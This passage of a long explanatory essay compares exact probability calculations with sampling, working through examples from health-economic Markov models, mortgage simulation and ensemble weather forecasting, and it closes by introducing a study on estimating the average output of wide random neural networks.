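If each year that ends with a patient sick costs $10,000, the expected cost per patient over three years is $10,000 × (0.08 + 0.136 + 0.1736) = $3,896.

A microsimulation follows one patient at a time and draws each year's state at random, using the probabilities in the row for the current state, like the simulation of the machine in the first section. A patient who falls sick in the second year and is still sick in the third costs $20,000. The microsimulation needs about 45,000 patients to bring the standard error of the average cost down to 1%, while the cohort model needs 18 multiplications.

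### What history costs

Now suppose the yearly risk of death is 30% in the first year after onset, 15% in the second and 10% from then on. A single "sick" state can't represent this, so the modeler replaces it with three:

| | Healthy | Sick, first year | Sick, second year | Sick, later | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sick, first year | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
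| Sick, second year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sick, later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Health economists call these tunnel states, because patients can pass through them only in a fixed order. *On the Use of Markov Models in Pharmacoeconomics* gives the example of severe dengue fever, in which a patient's chance of improving rises over the first two cycles and then levels off.

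Some changes in risk need no extra states. If everyone in the cohort starts at 65, their age is always 65 plus the number of years simulated, so the program can use a different matrix for each cycle. *Markov modeling in R* does this for breast cancer, taking the yearly risk of death in remission from life tables. Time since onset, however, varies among patients in the same cycle because they fall sick in different years. In the example, the average risk of death among the sick is 30% in the year after year 1, 23% after year 2 and 20% after year 3, as a growing share of them have been ill for longer. A modeler could put these averages into a single sick state, but would need the tunnel states or a simulation to calculate them.

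Each piece of patient history added to the model multiplies the number of states. If risk depends on years since onset (ten possible values), the number of past hospital stays (four) and smoking (two), the single state "sick" becomes 80 states.

One example is PATTERN, a model of stage II colon cancer described in *Modeling Personalized Adjuvant TreaTment in EaRly stage coloN cancer (PATTERN)* (Jongeneel, Greuter and colleagues, 2020). It has five clinical states: diagnosis, recurrence, and three kinds of death. The model runs in monthly cycles over the patient's lifetime, and the risk of death after a recurrence depends on how long ago it happened. Tracking that time with monthly tunnel states for thirty years would turn "recurrence" into 360 states, for a total of 364. Risk also depends on the tumor's growth stage, its side of the colon, the number of lymph nodes examined and a genetic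 marker. With two groups for each of the first three and three for the marker, there are 24 kinds of patient and 8,736 states for each age at diagnosis.

The calculation is still small. Patients never move between the 24 groups, so the program can run a separate copy of the model for each one. Nearly every state leads to three others, so a 30-year forecast for all 24 groups takes about 9 million multiplications. Jongeneel and colleagues concede that a cohort model seems a counterintuitive choice for such a complex problem, but they chose it for speed because they planned to repeat the calculation for many sets of parameters.

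Microsimulation does not need a separate state for each possible history. The heart disease model in *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission* has just two health states, alive and dead. The program records each simulated patient's age, sex, treatment and past hospital stays, and updates the risks after each new stay. A cohort model that counted up to nine stays for heart disease and nine for other causes would need 100 "alive" states for each combination of sex and treatment. Also recording which of the past 20 years contained the latest stay could raise that to 2,000.

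### When guidelines recommend microsimulation

NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has a Decision Support Unit that advises on methods. The unit's summary *Cost-Effectiveness Modelling Using Patient-Level Simulation* lists reasons to simulate individuals, including past events, interactions between people, competition for limited resources, and the limitations of fixed time intervals. In a yearly model, for instance, a patient who falls ill and dies within the same year has to be counted as moving directly from healthy to dead. The unit recommends choosing between methods case by case.

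Another reason on the list is that patients differ in ways that affect the outcome non-linearly. Suppose half the patients have a 2% yearly risk of death and half have 8%, while someone with the average blood test result would have 4%. A cohort model of this average patient predicts that 66% will survive for ten years. The correct figure is 63%, because the average risk starts at 5%, not 4%. After 30 years the prediction is too low, at 29% instead of 31%, because the high-risk patients die first and leave a healthier group. Running the cohort model once for each group removes the error, which is why PATTERN has separate copies. This becomes impractical when patients differ in many ways at once.

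### Expected cost and two kinds of spread

The expected cost of $3,896 describes hardly anyone. To find the distribution across patients, the cohort model needs a counter of sick years in the state, like the counter of broken days for the machine in the first section. The result is:

| Years sick | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.7832 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 0.0952 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 0.0704 |
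| 3 | $30,000 | 0.0512 |

More than three quarters of patients cost nothing, and the standard deviation of the cost per patient is $8,281. The yearly shares alone aren't enough to calculate that standard deviation, and treating the three years as independent would give only $5,784. A microsimulation gives the whole distribution without extra states.

A health service planning a budget needs a different spread, the variation in average cost from one population to another. An ordinary cohort model gives only the expected cost. With the counter, it also gives the standard deviation across patients, $8,281. For k independent patients, the standard deviation of the average is $8,281/√k, or $83 for a population of 10,000.

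Counts of patients follow a similar rule. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be one patient's probabilities of being healthy, sick and dead on a given date. If k patients are independent and start in the same state, the probability that k₁ are healthy, k₂ sick and k₃ dead is

k!/(k₁! k₂! k₃!) × p₁^(k₁) × p₂^(k₂) × p₃^(k₃)

This is the multinomial distribution. The last three factors give the probability that particular patients are in particular states, and the fraction is the number of ways to assign the patients to those states. For three patients in year 3, the probability of one in each state is 6 × 0.729 × 0.1736 × 0.0974 = 0.074. For 10,000 patients, there are about 50 million possible combinations of counts in the three states, and the formula gives the probability of any of them from the three state probabilities. The number of patients in a state with probability p has mean kp and variance kp(1 −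 p), so in year 3 we expect 1,736 of the 10,000 patients to be sick, with a standard deviation of 38.

Iskandar derived these results from the master equation, which also describes the gene switch. Iskandar and Berns (2022) give a simpler derivation in *Markov cohort state-transition model*. They checked the formulas on a four-state model by simulating a population of 10,000 patients 1,000 times. The simulated means and variances matched those from the formulas, which require no simulation.

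Random variation matters when the differences between treatments are small. For a cohort of 1,000 patients, PATTERN predicts 83 deaths from colon cancer within five years if doctors follow the Dutch guidelines on chemotherapy, 87 under actual practice and 77 if they use the genetic marker. In any real group of 1,000, the number would vary by about 9 from chance alone. If we simulated 1,000 patients under each strategy, the difference between actual practice and using the marker would have a standard error of 12 deaths, more than the predicted difference of 10. Reducing that error to one death per 1,000 would take about 150,000 simulated patients per strategy.

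The multinomial formula fails if patients infect one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an infection enters a ward of 100 patients, and that if it does, each patient has a 50% chance of catching it. Each patient's overall risk is 5%, so the expected number of cases is five. The standard deviation is 15.1 and the chance of no cases is 90%. If the cases were independent, the standard deviation would be 2.2 and the chance of no cases would be 0.6%.

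When infection spreads from patient to patient, even the expected number of cases can be wrong if it is calculated from averages. New cases depend on the number of infected people multiplied by the number still susceptible, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. An exact model must therefore track the counts for the whole population. If the people are identical and each is susceptible, infected or recovered, a population of 10,000 has the same 50 million combinations of counts as before, but each is now a state in the calculation. If the people all differ, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

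### Simulating mortgages

Lenders face the same problem with loans. Ward (2018), in *The Information Theoretically Efficient Model (ITEM)*, considers a model of US home mortgages. Each month, a borrower who is up to date can make the usual payment, miss it or repay the whole loan. The number of months since a borrower last missed a payment is one of the best predictors of another missed payment. There are about 60 million mortgages, and lenders want forecasts under about 20 scenarios for interest rates and house prices. Running 1,000 simulations of 100 months for each loan under each scenario means simulating 1.2 × 10¹⁴ loan-months, which takes about 110,000 hours of processor time.

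Ward argues that simulation usually takes several times less computation than matrix multiplication. The slow step is calculating next month's probabilities from the loan's characteristics. An exact calculation has to do this for every status the loan might have, including rare ones such as foreclosure, while a simulation does it only for the status the loan is in. With ten statuses, a simulated month therefore takes about a tenth of the work. Both methods have to simulate interest rates and house prices. Ward admits that simulation adds substantial noise and may need more runs, but says it still takes less computation in typical use, especially when the lender needs only the total for a pool of loans. The paper's experiments are about fitting the model to data, so they don't test this claim.

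A variance formula can test it. Call one simulated future of interest rates and house prices an economic path. Let B be the variance of the default rate between economic paths, and W the average variance of a single loan's outcome once the path is known. For a pool of k similar loans, the variance of the result from one path is

- exact calculation for each loan: B
- one simulated run for each loan: B + W/k

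Suppose the default rate averages 2% and has a standard deviation of one percentage point between paths. Then B = 0.0001 and W = 0.02 × 0.98 − 0.0001 = 0.0195. For the same accuracy, simulation needs 1 + W/(kB) = 1 + 195/k times as many paths, but each takes a tenth of the work:

| Loans in the pool | Economic paths, relative to the exact method | Total work, relative to the exact method |
|---|---|---|
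| 1 | 196 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 2.95 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

So Ward is right about large pools but not about single loans. The break-even point in this example is about 22 loans. It would be higher if the exact program skipped statuses with negligible probability, as finite state projection does, because the advantage per path would then be less than tenfold.

Dependence on history favors simulation. Strictly speaking, matrix multiplication can handle predictors such as the time since the last missed payment, although Ward writes that it can't. The modeler can add tunnel states, but these require more computation. Tracking up to 120 months would split "up to date" into 121 states and raise the total from 10 to 130. If the program computed the probabilities for all of them every month, simulation would take less computation for any pool of two or more loans.

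Ward also proposes a hybrid method for loans that are up to date. As long as the borrower keeps paying, the history is known, so the program can calculate the exact probability that the borrower will pay on time, repay the whole loan or miss a first payment in each month. It then draws the month of the first missed payment at random and simulates only what follows. The forecast averages the exact and simulated parts, weighting the exact part by the probability that the borrower never misses a payment and the simulated part by the probability that the borrower misses at least one.

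For example, suppose 0.2% of up-to-date borrowers miss a payment each month and 1% repay the loan. Over five years, 8.6% miss a payment. If a tenth of those loans end in foreclosure, the overall probability of foreclosure is 0.86%. A plain simulation run has a variance of 0.0086 × 0.9914 = 0.0085, and a hybrid run has a variance of 0.086² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00066, so the hybrid needs about a thirteenth as many runs for the same precision. Ward estimates that the hybrid computes probabilities for about 1.5 statuses per month on average, so it would still take less than an eighth of the work of plain simulation.

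### Uncertain parameters

Health economists use probabilistic sensitivity analysis to measure the effect of uncertainty in the transition probabilities. They draw a set of parameters from a distribution of plausible values, solve the model, and repeat this many times.

In the three-state example, suppose the probabilities for healthy people come from 1,000 patient-years of records, in which 900 stayed healthy, 80 fell sick and 20 died. Iskandar and Berns recommend a Dirichlet distribution for such data. Each draw from it is a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Solving the cohort model for each draw gives expected costs with a standard deviation of $394. That is almost five times the chance variation of $83 between populations of 10,000, and it doesn't shrink in a larger population, because a wrong estimate affects every patient.

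With a microsimulation, this becomes a simulation inside a simulation: for each set of parameters, the program has to simulate k patients. The formula from the mortgage example applies again. B is now the variance of the expected cost between parameter sets, 394², and W is the variance between patients, 8,281². The average costs from the different sets have variance B + W/k, so their spread is too wide as a measure of parameter uncertainty:

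| Patients per parameter set | Standard deviation of the average cost |
|---|---|
| 100 | $917 |
| 1,000 | $473 |
| 10,000 | $402 |
| 100,000 | $395 |
| Exact solution | $394 |

If the forecast is for the average cost in a real population of 10,000, $402 is the right answer because it includes chance differences between patients. To isolate uncertainty in the parameters, the forecaster has to remove W/k.

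One way is to simulate so many patients that W/k becomes negligible. With 1,000 parameter sets and 10,000 patients each, this means simulating 10 million patients, while the cohort model needs only 18,000 multiplications for the same 1,000 sets. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Level Simulation Models* (O'Hagan, Stevenson and Madan, 2007) describes another way, based on the analysis of variance. The program estimates W from the differences between patients with the same parameters and subtracts W/k instead of making it small. The paper also gives formulas for the best sample sizes and reports that the method typically reduces the computation very substantially.

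A simplified version of the calculation shows why. With R parameter sets, the relative standard error of the estimate of B is approximately

√(2/R) × (1 + W/(kB))

For a fixed total of Rk patients, this is smallest when k = W/B, which is about 440 in the example. The factor in brackets is then 2, so matching the accuracy of 1,000 exact solutions takes 4,000 parameter sets, or 1.76 million patients. With 10,000 patients per set, the same accuracy would take 10.9 million patients. If the forecaster wants only the overall expected cost, simulating one patient per set is best, since each patient then provides a new draw of the parameters.

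*The Need for Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis Is Not a Reason to Prefer Cohort Models to Microsimulation* (Barton, 2012) calls the opposite view "a persistent myth". Barton accepts that converting a simple cohort model to a microsimulation makes it slower, but distinguishes this case from models with complex patient pathways. The example supports the distinction. For each cycle, the exact method takes 1,000 × M multiplications, where M is the number of non-zero entries in the matrix, while nested simulation takes up to 1.76 million random draws. The break-even point is therefore about 1,760 non-zero entries, or more if a draw takes longer than a multiplication.

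PATTERN's 24 copies would have about 26,000 non-zero entries, well above that figure. But PATTERN compares strategies that differ by only a few deaths per 1,000 patients. Chance differences between patients are large compared with that effect, so each parameter set would need many more than 440 patients, which raises the break-even point.

### Two models of type 2 diabetes

Willis, Fridhammar and colleagues compared a cohort model and a microsimulation of type 2 diabetes in *Comparing the Cohort and Micro-Simulation Modeling Approaches in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*. The disease is hard to represent in a cohort model because it can damage the eyes, nerves, kidneys, heart and brain, and each complication can affect the risk of others. The cohort model limits the number of states by using parallel Markov chains, as *Long term cost-effectiveness analysis of IDegLira* describes in a recent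 application to Chinese patients. Two chains with 100 states each need 200 probabilities, while a single chain with every combination would need 10,000. But separate chains don't record which complications occur together in the same patient.

Willis and colleagues gave the two models the same risk equations for heart disease, stroke and death, and made their treatment rules as similar as possible. They compared a hypothetical treatment with a control over 40 years, using 1,000 parameter sets, and the microsimulation followed 2,000 patients for each set. Health gains are in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year:

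| | Cohort model | Microsimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 45 minutes | 30 hours |
| Extra cost per patient | CAN$3,719 | CAN$5,098 |
| QALYs gained per patient | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Extra cost per QALY gained | CAN$5,542 | CAN$7,059 |

The microsimulation took 40 times as long as the cohort model and gave a 27% higher cost per QALY. Both results are far below CAN$50,000, the study's threshold for good value, so they lead to the same decision. Across this case and 17 variations, the average cost per QALY was almost the same, at CAN$10,299 for the cohort model and CAN$10,417 for the microsimulation.

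The models agreed less closely on each treatment on its own. In a simpler test with identical patients, the cohort model predicted that men would live about a year longer than in the microsimulation, and women 0.6 years longer, with or without the treatment. Most of this error cancels out when the forecaster subtracts one treatment's result from the other's. Willis and colleagues attribute the longer survival to using average patients, but in this test all patients of the same sex started with the same characteristics, and their blood test values stayed constant. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in how the models handle kidney disease, which the researchers could not fully align.

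The cohort model also gave intervals for QALYs about twice as wide as the microsimulation's, mainly because of the uncertainty it assigned to the rate of low blood sugar episodes. By the variance formula, simulating only 2,000 patients per parameter set should widen the microsimulation's intervals, but this sampling error affected the width less than that one input did.

There was less agreement in *Medical decision making*, a study of the diabetes drug tirzepatide. A microsimulation predicted significantly more deaths and more of most complications than a cohort model, though both gave the same stroke rate, 6.8%. Statistical significance means little here, because simulating enough patients makes even a tiny difference between two models significant. The available trial had followed patients for only a year, so the study could not determine which model was more accurate.

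## Weather: why forecasters sample

The equations of a conventional weather model are deterministic, unlike the models in earlier sections, where chance enters at every step. The state of the atmosphere at one moment fixes its state at every later moment. Forecasts are still uncertain because measurements have gaps and errors, so forecasters know the starting state only roughly, and small errors grow. The University of Maryland's *Ensemble forecasting* (2006) recounts that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in the 1960s that this growth destroys all forecasting skill after about two weeks.

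When Edward Epstein published *Stochastic dynamic prediction* in 1969, forecasters chose the most plausible starting state and computed a single forecast from it. Epstein proposed starting from a probability distribution over states and computing how the equations change it over time.

In a second paper that year, Epstein used the example of an object slowed by friction to show why a best guess isn't enough. The object's speed after t seconds is v₀e^(−kt). The starting speed v₀ is 10 meters per second with a standard deviation of 1, and the friction coefficient k is 0.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.00003. After 20,000 seconds, the best guesses for v₀ and k give a speed of 1.35, but the average over their possible values is 1.59. The average is higher because a low k raises the speed more than an equally unusual high k lowers it. Science of Doom's *ensemble forecasting* (2014) repeats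 the calculation with 1,000 random pairs of values. The spread of the speeds grows until around 9,000 seconds and then shrinks, even though every object is slowing down throughout.

### The Liouville equation

For a single variable x that changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), let ρ(x, t) be the probability density, so that the probability of finding the system between x and x + dx is ρ(x, t)dx. Probability flows into this small interval at one end at the rate f(x)ρ(x, t) and out at the other end at the rate f(x+dx)ρ(x+dx, t). None appears or disappears on the way, so the density changes by the difference between the two:

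∂ρ/∂t = −∂(fρ)/∂x

This is the Liouville equation, named after Joseph Liouville, who published the result behind it in 1838. Like the master equation for the gene switch, it tracks how probability moves among states, but here the states form a continuum and each has only one possible future. With several variables, the right side has one such term for each variable.

Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, gives a general solution. Every point x at time t has exactly one starting point ξ from which the system reaches it. The density at x is the initial density at ξ, multiplied by a factor for the stretching or squeezing along the way:

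ρ(x, t) = ρ₀(ξ) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ f′(x(s)) ds)

Here x(s) is the path from ξ to x. Neighboring paths move apart where f′ is positive, which lowers the density, and move together where f′ is negative, which raises it.

### A bell curve that splits in two

Ehrendorfer's example is dx/dt = x − x³. The system stays at 0 if it starts exactly there, but any small deviation grows until x settles near −1 or +1. The initial distribution is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In this case there is a formula for the starting point:

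ξ = xe^(−t)/√(1 − x² + x²e^(−2t))

At time 3, the calculation gives these densities for positive x, and the negative side is a mirror image:

| x | Starting point ξ | Initial density at ξ | Stretching factor | Density at time 3 | Bell curve with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 3.83 | 0.077 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.102 | 2.37 | 0.592 | 1.40 | 0.26 |
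| 0.96 | 0.168 | 0.97 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | none | – | – | 0 | 0.15 |

The bell curve has split into two humps, with peaks near −0.96 and +0.96. The mean is still 0, but the density there is less than a tenth of its value at the peaks. The variance is 0.564. A forecaster who knew only the mean and variance and assumed a bell curve would put the chance of a value between −0.5 and 0.5 at 49%, when it is 23%. They would also put the chance of a value below −1 or above +1 at 18%, when such values are practically impossible.

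Small changes in the starting distribution strongly affect the forecast. No path can cross 0, so the probability of ending on the positive side equals the probability of starting there. Moving the center of the initial bell curve from 0 to 0.05 raises that probability from 50% to 69%, and moving it to 0.1 raises it to 84%.

### One point is easy, one variable is hard

The solution appears to give the exact density with little computation. To find the density at a chosen point, a program traces one path back to its start and adds up the stretching along it. Ehrendorfer also does this for Lorenz's 1984 three-variable model of the atmosphere. The region of high density starts as a sphere, stretches in the direction in which errors grow fastest, and then bends.

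But forecasters rarely want the density at one point, because a point specifies every variable in the model at once. They want the distribution of one variable, such as tomorrow's temperature in Vienna, whatever the others turn out to be. For three variables x, y and z, the density of x alone is

ρ(x, t) = ∫∫ ρ(x, y, z, t) dy dz

To compute this integral on a grid, a program needs the density at many combinations of y and z. If it divides each variable's range into ten intervals, the grid has 1,000 cells for three variables and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Weather models had several million variables by the 1990s.

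Tracing paths back also becomes difficult in a realistic model. Palmer recalls in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* that when a colleague added random noise to a model's starting state, the model's diffusion damped the noise exponentially. In a backward calculation, the diffusion terms would amplify rounding errors exponentially. If the model includes random forcing to represent its own errors, many starting points can lead to the same final point, so there is no single path to trace. The Liouville equation then gains a diffusion term and becomes the Fokker–Planck equation, while a simulation needs only an extra random draw at each time step.

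Roulston (2002) says that explicitly calculating the full distribution for a modern weather model is computationally impossible. Palmer says that a simplified equation with few variables can't reliably replace the full one.

### Epstein's compromise

Epstein knew that the full equation was out of reach, so he proposed forecasting only the means, variances and covariances. Ehrendorfer explains the method with a single variable that follows dx/dt = ax² + bx + c. Taking averages on both sides gives the rate of change of the mean μ:

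dμ/dt = aμ² + bμ + c + aσ²

The last term appears because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance σ². For example, the values 1 and 3 have an average of 2, whose square is 4, but their squares average 5. To forecast the mean, then, we also need the variance, which has its own equation:

dσ²/dt = 4aμσ² + 2bσ² + 2aθ

Here θ is the third central moment, the average of (x − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The equation for θ contains the fourth moment, and so on without end. Epstein wrote that forecasting even the mean exactly requires all the moments, which amounts to knowing the whole distribution.

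A closure assumption ends the chain of moment equations by replacing the first missing moment with a guess. Epstein assumed that the third moments cancel out in the equations for the covariances. He tested this on a three-variable model by Lorenz, comparing his results with 500 simulation runs. According to the University of Maryland notes, the two agreed well for at least several simulated days.

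Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, compares both approximations with the exact solution of the Liouville equation in a small nonlinear system. We can do the same for dx/dt = x − x³. Because of the cube, the variance equation here contains the fourth moment:

dσ²/dt = 2σ² − 2E[x⁴]

A natural closure is to use the bell curve's fourth moment, 3σ⁴. For the Monte Carlo forecast, the table gives the exact value and the standard error of 500 runs:

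| | Variance at time 1 | Variance at time 3 | Two humps visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.0629 | 0.564 | Yes |
| Moment equations with closure | 0.0620 | 0.309 | No |
| 500 runs | 0.063 ± 0.004 | 0.564 ± 0.014 | Yes |

At time 1 the distribution is still close to a bell curve, and the moment equations are more accurate than 500 runs. By time 3 their variance is 45% too low. With only 50 runs, the simulation's standard error at time 3 would be 0.044, far smaller than the closure's error of 0.255. Adding more runs reduces the simulation's error, but solving the moment equations more accurately doesn't reduce the error from the closure.

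Tribbia (2017), in *Historical Review*, identifies the main obstacle as the number of equations rather than closure. A model with N variables needs one equation for each of its N means, N variances and N(N − 1)/2 covariances, or N(N + 3)/2 in total. That is nine equations for three variables and about 500 billion for a million variables. Solving those 500 billion takes about as much work as running the weather model 500,000 times.

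### Leith's small sample

Cecil Leith (1974) examined a method that needs less computation. A forecaster draws a few starting states at random from the initial distribution, runs the model from each, and uses the resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, in place of the full distribution. Lorenz had outlined a similar procedure in the mid-1960s. Leith used a theoretical model of two-dimensional turbulence to study how much skill forecasts would lose with a small sample.

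The result is easiest to derive for a horizon so long that the forecast has lost all connection with the real weather. Let U be the variance of the weather around its long-term average. If we forecast the average every time, the mean squared error is U. A single model run is then like a random day from the climate record, so its own variance adds to that of the real weather, and the error is 2U. The average of m independent runs has a variance of only U/m, which makes the error

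U + U/m = (1 + 1/m)U

One run therefore has an error of 2U, eight runs 1.125U and fifty runs 1.02U. Eight runs remove seven eighths of the avoidable error, and Leith suggested that as few as eight would be adequate for the best single estimate. He warned that estimating the forecast's uncertainty might take more runs.

At useful horizons the benefit comes from the same averaging, which damps the small-scale patterns the runs disagree on and keeps the large-scale ones they agree on. Leith found that, with observations about as detailed as those of the early 1970s, wind forecasts improved considerably for two to five days ahead. With the better satellite data expected in the 1980s, they improved most at six to ten days.

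Regular use had to wait for faster computers. In November 1985 the British Met Office began making monthly forecasts from seven runs, with starting times 12 hours apart. Palmer, who worked on the system, believes it was the first real-time probability forecast from an ensemble of atmospheric model runs. Toth and Kalnay (1995) report in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method* that daily ensemble forecasting began in the United States in December 1992 with 14 forecasts, and that the number rose to 46 in March 1994.

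These ensembles weren't purely random samples. Most random errors in the starting state die out, and a small sample of them can miss the few patterns that grow. Toth and Kalnay's breeding method finds growing patterns in five steps:

1. Add a small arbitrary disturbance to today's estimated state.
2. Run the model for a short time, such as a day, with and without the disturbance.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
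4. Scale the difference down to the size of the original disturbance.
5. Add it to the next day's estimated state and repeat.

After three or four days, the fastest-growing patterns dominate the difference. Starting an ensemble from these patterns makes better use of a few runs, but the usual formulas for sampling error then apply only approximately.

### Why millions of variables don't matter

Monte Carlo avoids the large grid because it never computes the density. Let M(x₀) be the state that the model reaches from the starting state x₀, and let g be the quantity we want to forecast, such as the temperature in Vienna. Ehrendorfer describes the following identity as the basis of ensemble forecasting:

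E[g] = ∫ g(M(x₀)) ρ₀(x₀) dx₀

The right side is an average over starting states, so we can estimate it by drawing N of them, running the model from each and averaging the results. If the predicted temperature has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√N. Like the number of states in the earlier examples, the number of variables doesn't appear in this formula. With a standard deviation of 2°C, 50 runs give a standard error of 0.28°C, whether the model has three variables or ten million.

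This holds for a fixed quantity, but not for the joint distribution of all the variables, or even for their complete covariance matrix. Fifty runs can differ from their average in at most 49 independent directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them shows no variation in the millions of other directions. Particle filters have a related difficulty in large models, because they must weight each run by how well it fits all the observations at once.

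A larger sample does not correct errors in the model either. *Predicting the uncertainty of numerical weather forecasts* (Ehrendorfer, 1997) reports that errors in the model and in the starting state were then believed to contribute about equally to forecast errors two to five days ahead. Even an exact solution of the Liouville equation would include only the errors in the starting state. Science of Doom reproduces a test in which single-model ensembles were overconfident, and events they forecast with 80% probability happened only about 60% of the time. An ensemble that combined several models was much better calibrated.

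### What fifty runs miss

Leith's figure of eight runs was for estimating the average, which can hide what users most need to know. In October 1987 forecasters failed to predict a violent storm that hit southern England. Palmer argues that knowing the forecast was unreliable that day would have helped little. A good ensemble could have warned people that hurricane-force gusts were possible. He estimates that 30 or more runs are needed to estimate probabilities without large sampling errors, especially for extreme events.

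Larger ensembles still add information well beyond that. *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems* (2016) tested up to 256 runs on chaotic equations and on an electronic circuit that the model described well but imperfectly. It scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability density the forecast had given to the actual outcome. For some horizons, the score was still improving between 128 and 256 runs. In a simpler test with known distributions, doubling the ensemble helped more for a distribution with two humps than for a bell curve.

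The shortage of runs is worst in the tails. The table shows the chance that an event occurs in none of the runs, assuming that the runs are independent and the model is right:

| Probability of the event | 50 runs | 1,000 runs | 7,424 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 0.06% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 48% |

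Percentiles show the same pattern. The 95th percentile is the value that the quantity exceeds with a probability of only 5%. For a large number of runs n, the standard error of the estimated percentile is

√(p(1 − p)/n)/f(q)

where p is the percentile as a fraction, q its true value and f(q) the probability density there. In the tail the density is low, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in degrees. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 2.1σ/√n for the 95th percentile and 9.4σ/√n for the 99.9th, compared with σ/√n for the mean. Estimating the 99.9th percentile as accurately as the mean therefore takes about 88 times as many runs.

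Craig, Tempest and colleagues (2023) checked this theory with 1,000 runs of a regional weather model on a 2-kilometer grid. With enough runs, the uncertainty of the temperature forecast shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The tail of the distribution required more runs. They conclude that current ensembles are probably much too small.

Forecasting centers have kept ensembles small because more runs leave less computing time for detail. Leutbecher notes in *Ensemble size* that computing time is proportional to the number of runs, so a smaller ensemble can free time for a finer grid. Halving the horizontal grid spacing creates four times as many grid columns and usually requires time steps half as long, so each run takes about eight times as much computing time. The same total computing time could instead increase an ensemble from 50 runs to 400.

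### Machine-learned models and cheap runs

Machine learning has changed this trade-off. A machine-learned weather model is a neural network trained on reconstructions of past weather. It predicts the state a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the next starting point. Training takes a lot of computation, but each run afterwards takes far less than solving the physical equations.

Forecasting centers now use such ensembles routinely. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into operation alongside its conventional ensemble in July 2025. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with a 31-run ensemble that needs about 9% of the computing resources its conventional one uses. In the agency's early results, the new ensemble's forecasts remained skillful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those of the conventional ensemble. The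 agency also combines the two into a 62-run ensemble.

Researchers have used the saved computing time to run much larger ensembles. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) explains that conventional climate modeling has reached ensembles of about a hundred runs, too few to study events such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which has no modern precedent. Its alternative combines several separately trained versions of a neural network with 128 starting disturbances for each version, generated by the breeding method. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) used this design to produce 7,424-run hindcasts (forecasts made after the event, from the conditions at an earlier date) for the summer of 2023.

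Increasing an ensemble from 50 runs to 7,424 reduces the sampling error by a factor of 12 and reaches further into the tail. If a temperature forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, the hottest of 50 runs is on average about 4.5°C above the mean, and the hottest of 7,424 about 7.5°C. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) found that the large ensemble had long upper tails of heat extremes that conventional 50-run ensembles missed. Extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of extremes by fitting a curve to the available data, also failed to show the full range, so fitting a curve to a small sample is not a dependable substitute for more runs.

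The experiment compared large and small ensembles at the same horizon, so its results concern the effect of ensemble size, not how often to expect such heat. All the runs of a hindcast begin from nearly the same weather, so 7,424 runs describe what could have followed from one situation rather than 7,424 independent summers. According to the 2026 paper, estimating how many years pass between such extremes would require more starting dates and longer runs.

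Model error is also harder to judge in the tail. A neural network learns from past weather, which contains few or no examples of record heat, and running it more times doesn't show whether its most extreme forecasts are physically realistic. The 2026 paper recommends that future large ensembles use networks trained from the start to produce ensembles, and that researchers test them on extremes.

Storing and analyzing the output also becomes a constraint. A quarter-degree global grid has about a million points, so one variable at one time takes about 31 GB for 7,424 runs, at 4 bytes per number. For forecasters who lack the resources for so many runs, the 2026 paper suggests smaller ensembles or a focus on particular regions.

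## Random neural networks: an approximate distribution against sampling

In weather forecasting, sampling worked better than approximating the distribution by its means and covariances. A May 2026 study from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the safety of advanced AI, found the opposite for another problem with many dimensions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average output of a neural network without running the network. For sufficiently wide networks, the result was more accurate than a Monte Carlo estimate that used the same amount of arithmetic.

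The networks in the study take n numbers as input and pass them through L hidden layers of n units each. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to that sum. The activation is usually the ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A final set of weighted sums gives the output. In this section, n is the network's width and L is its depth.

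The computer draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set up a network before training. The weights are then fixed and known, and only the input is random, consisting of n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to find the average output of this particular network over all inputs.

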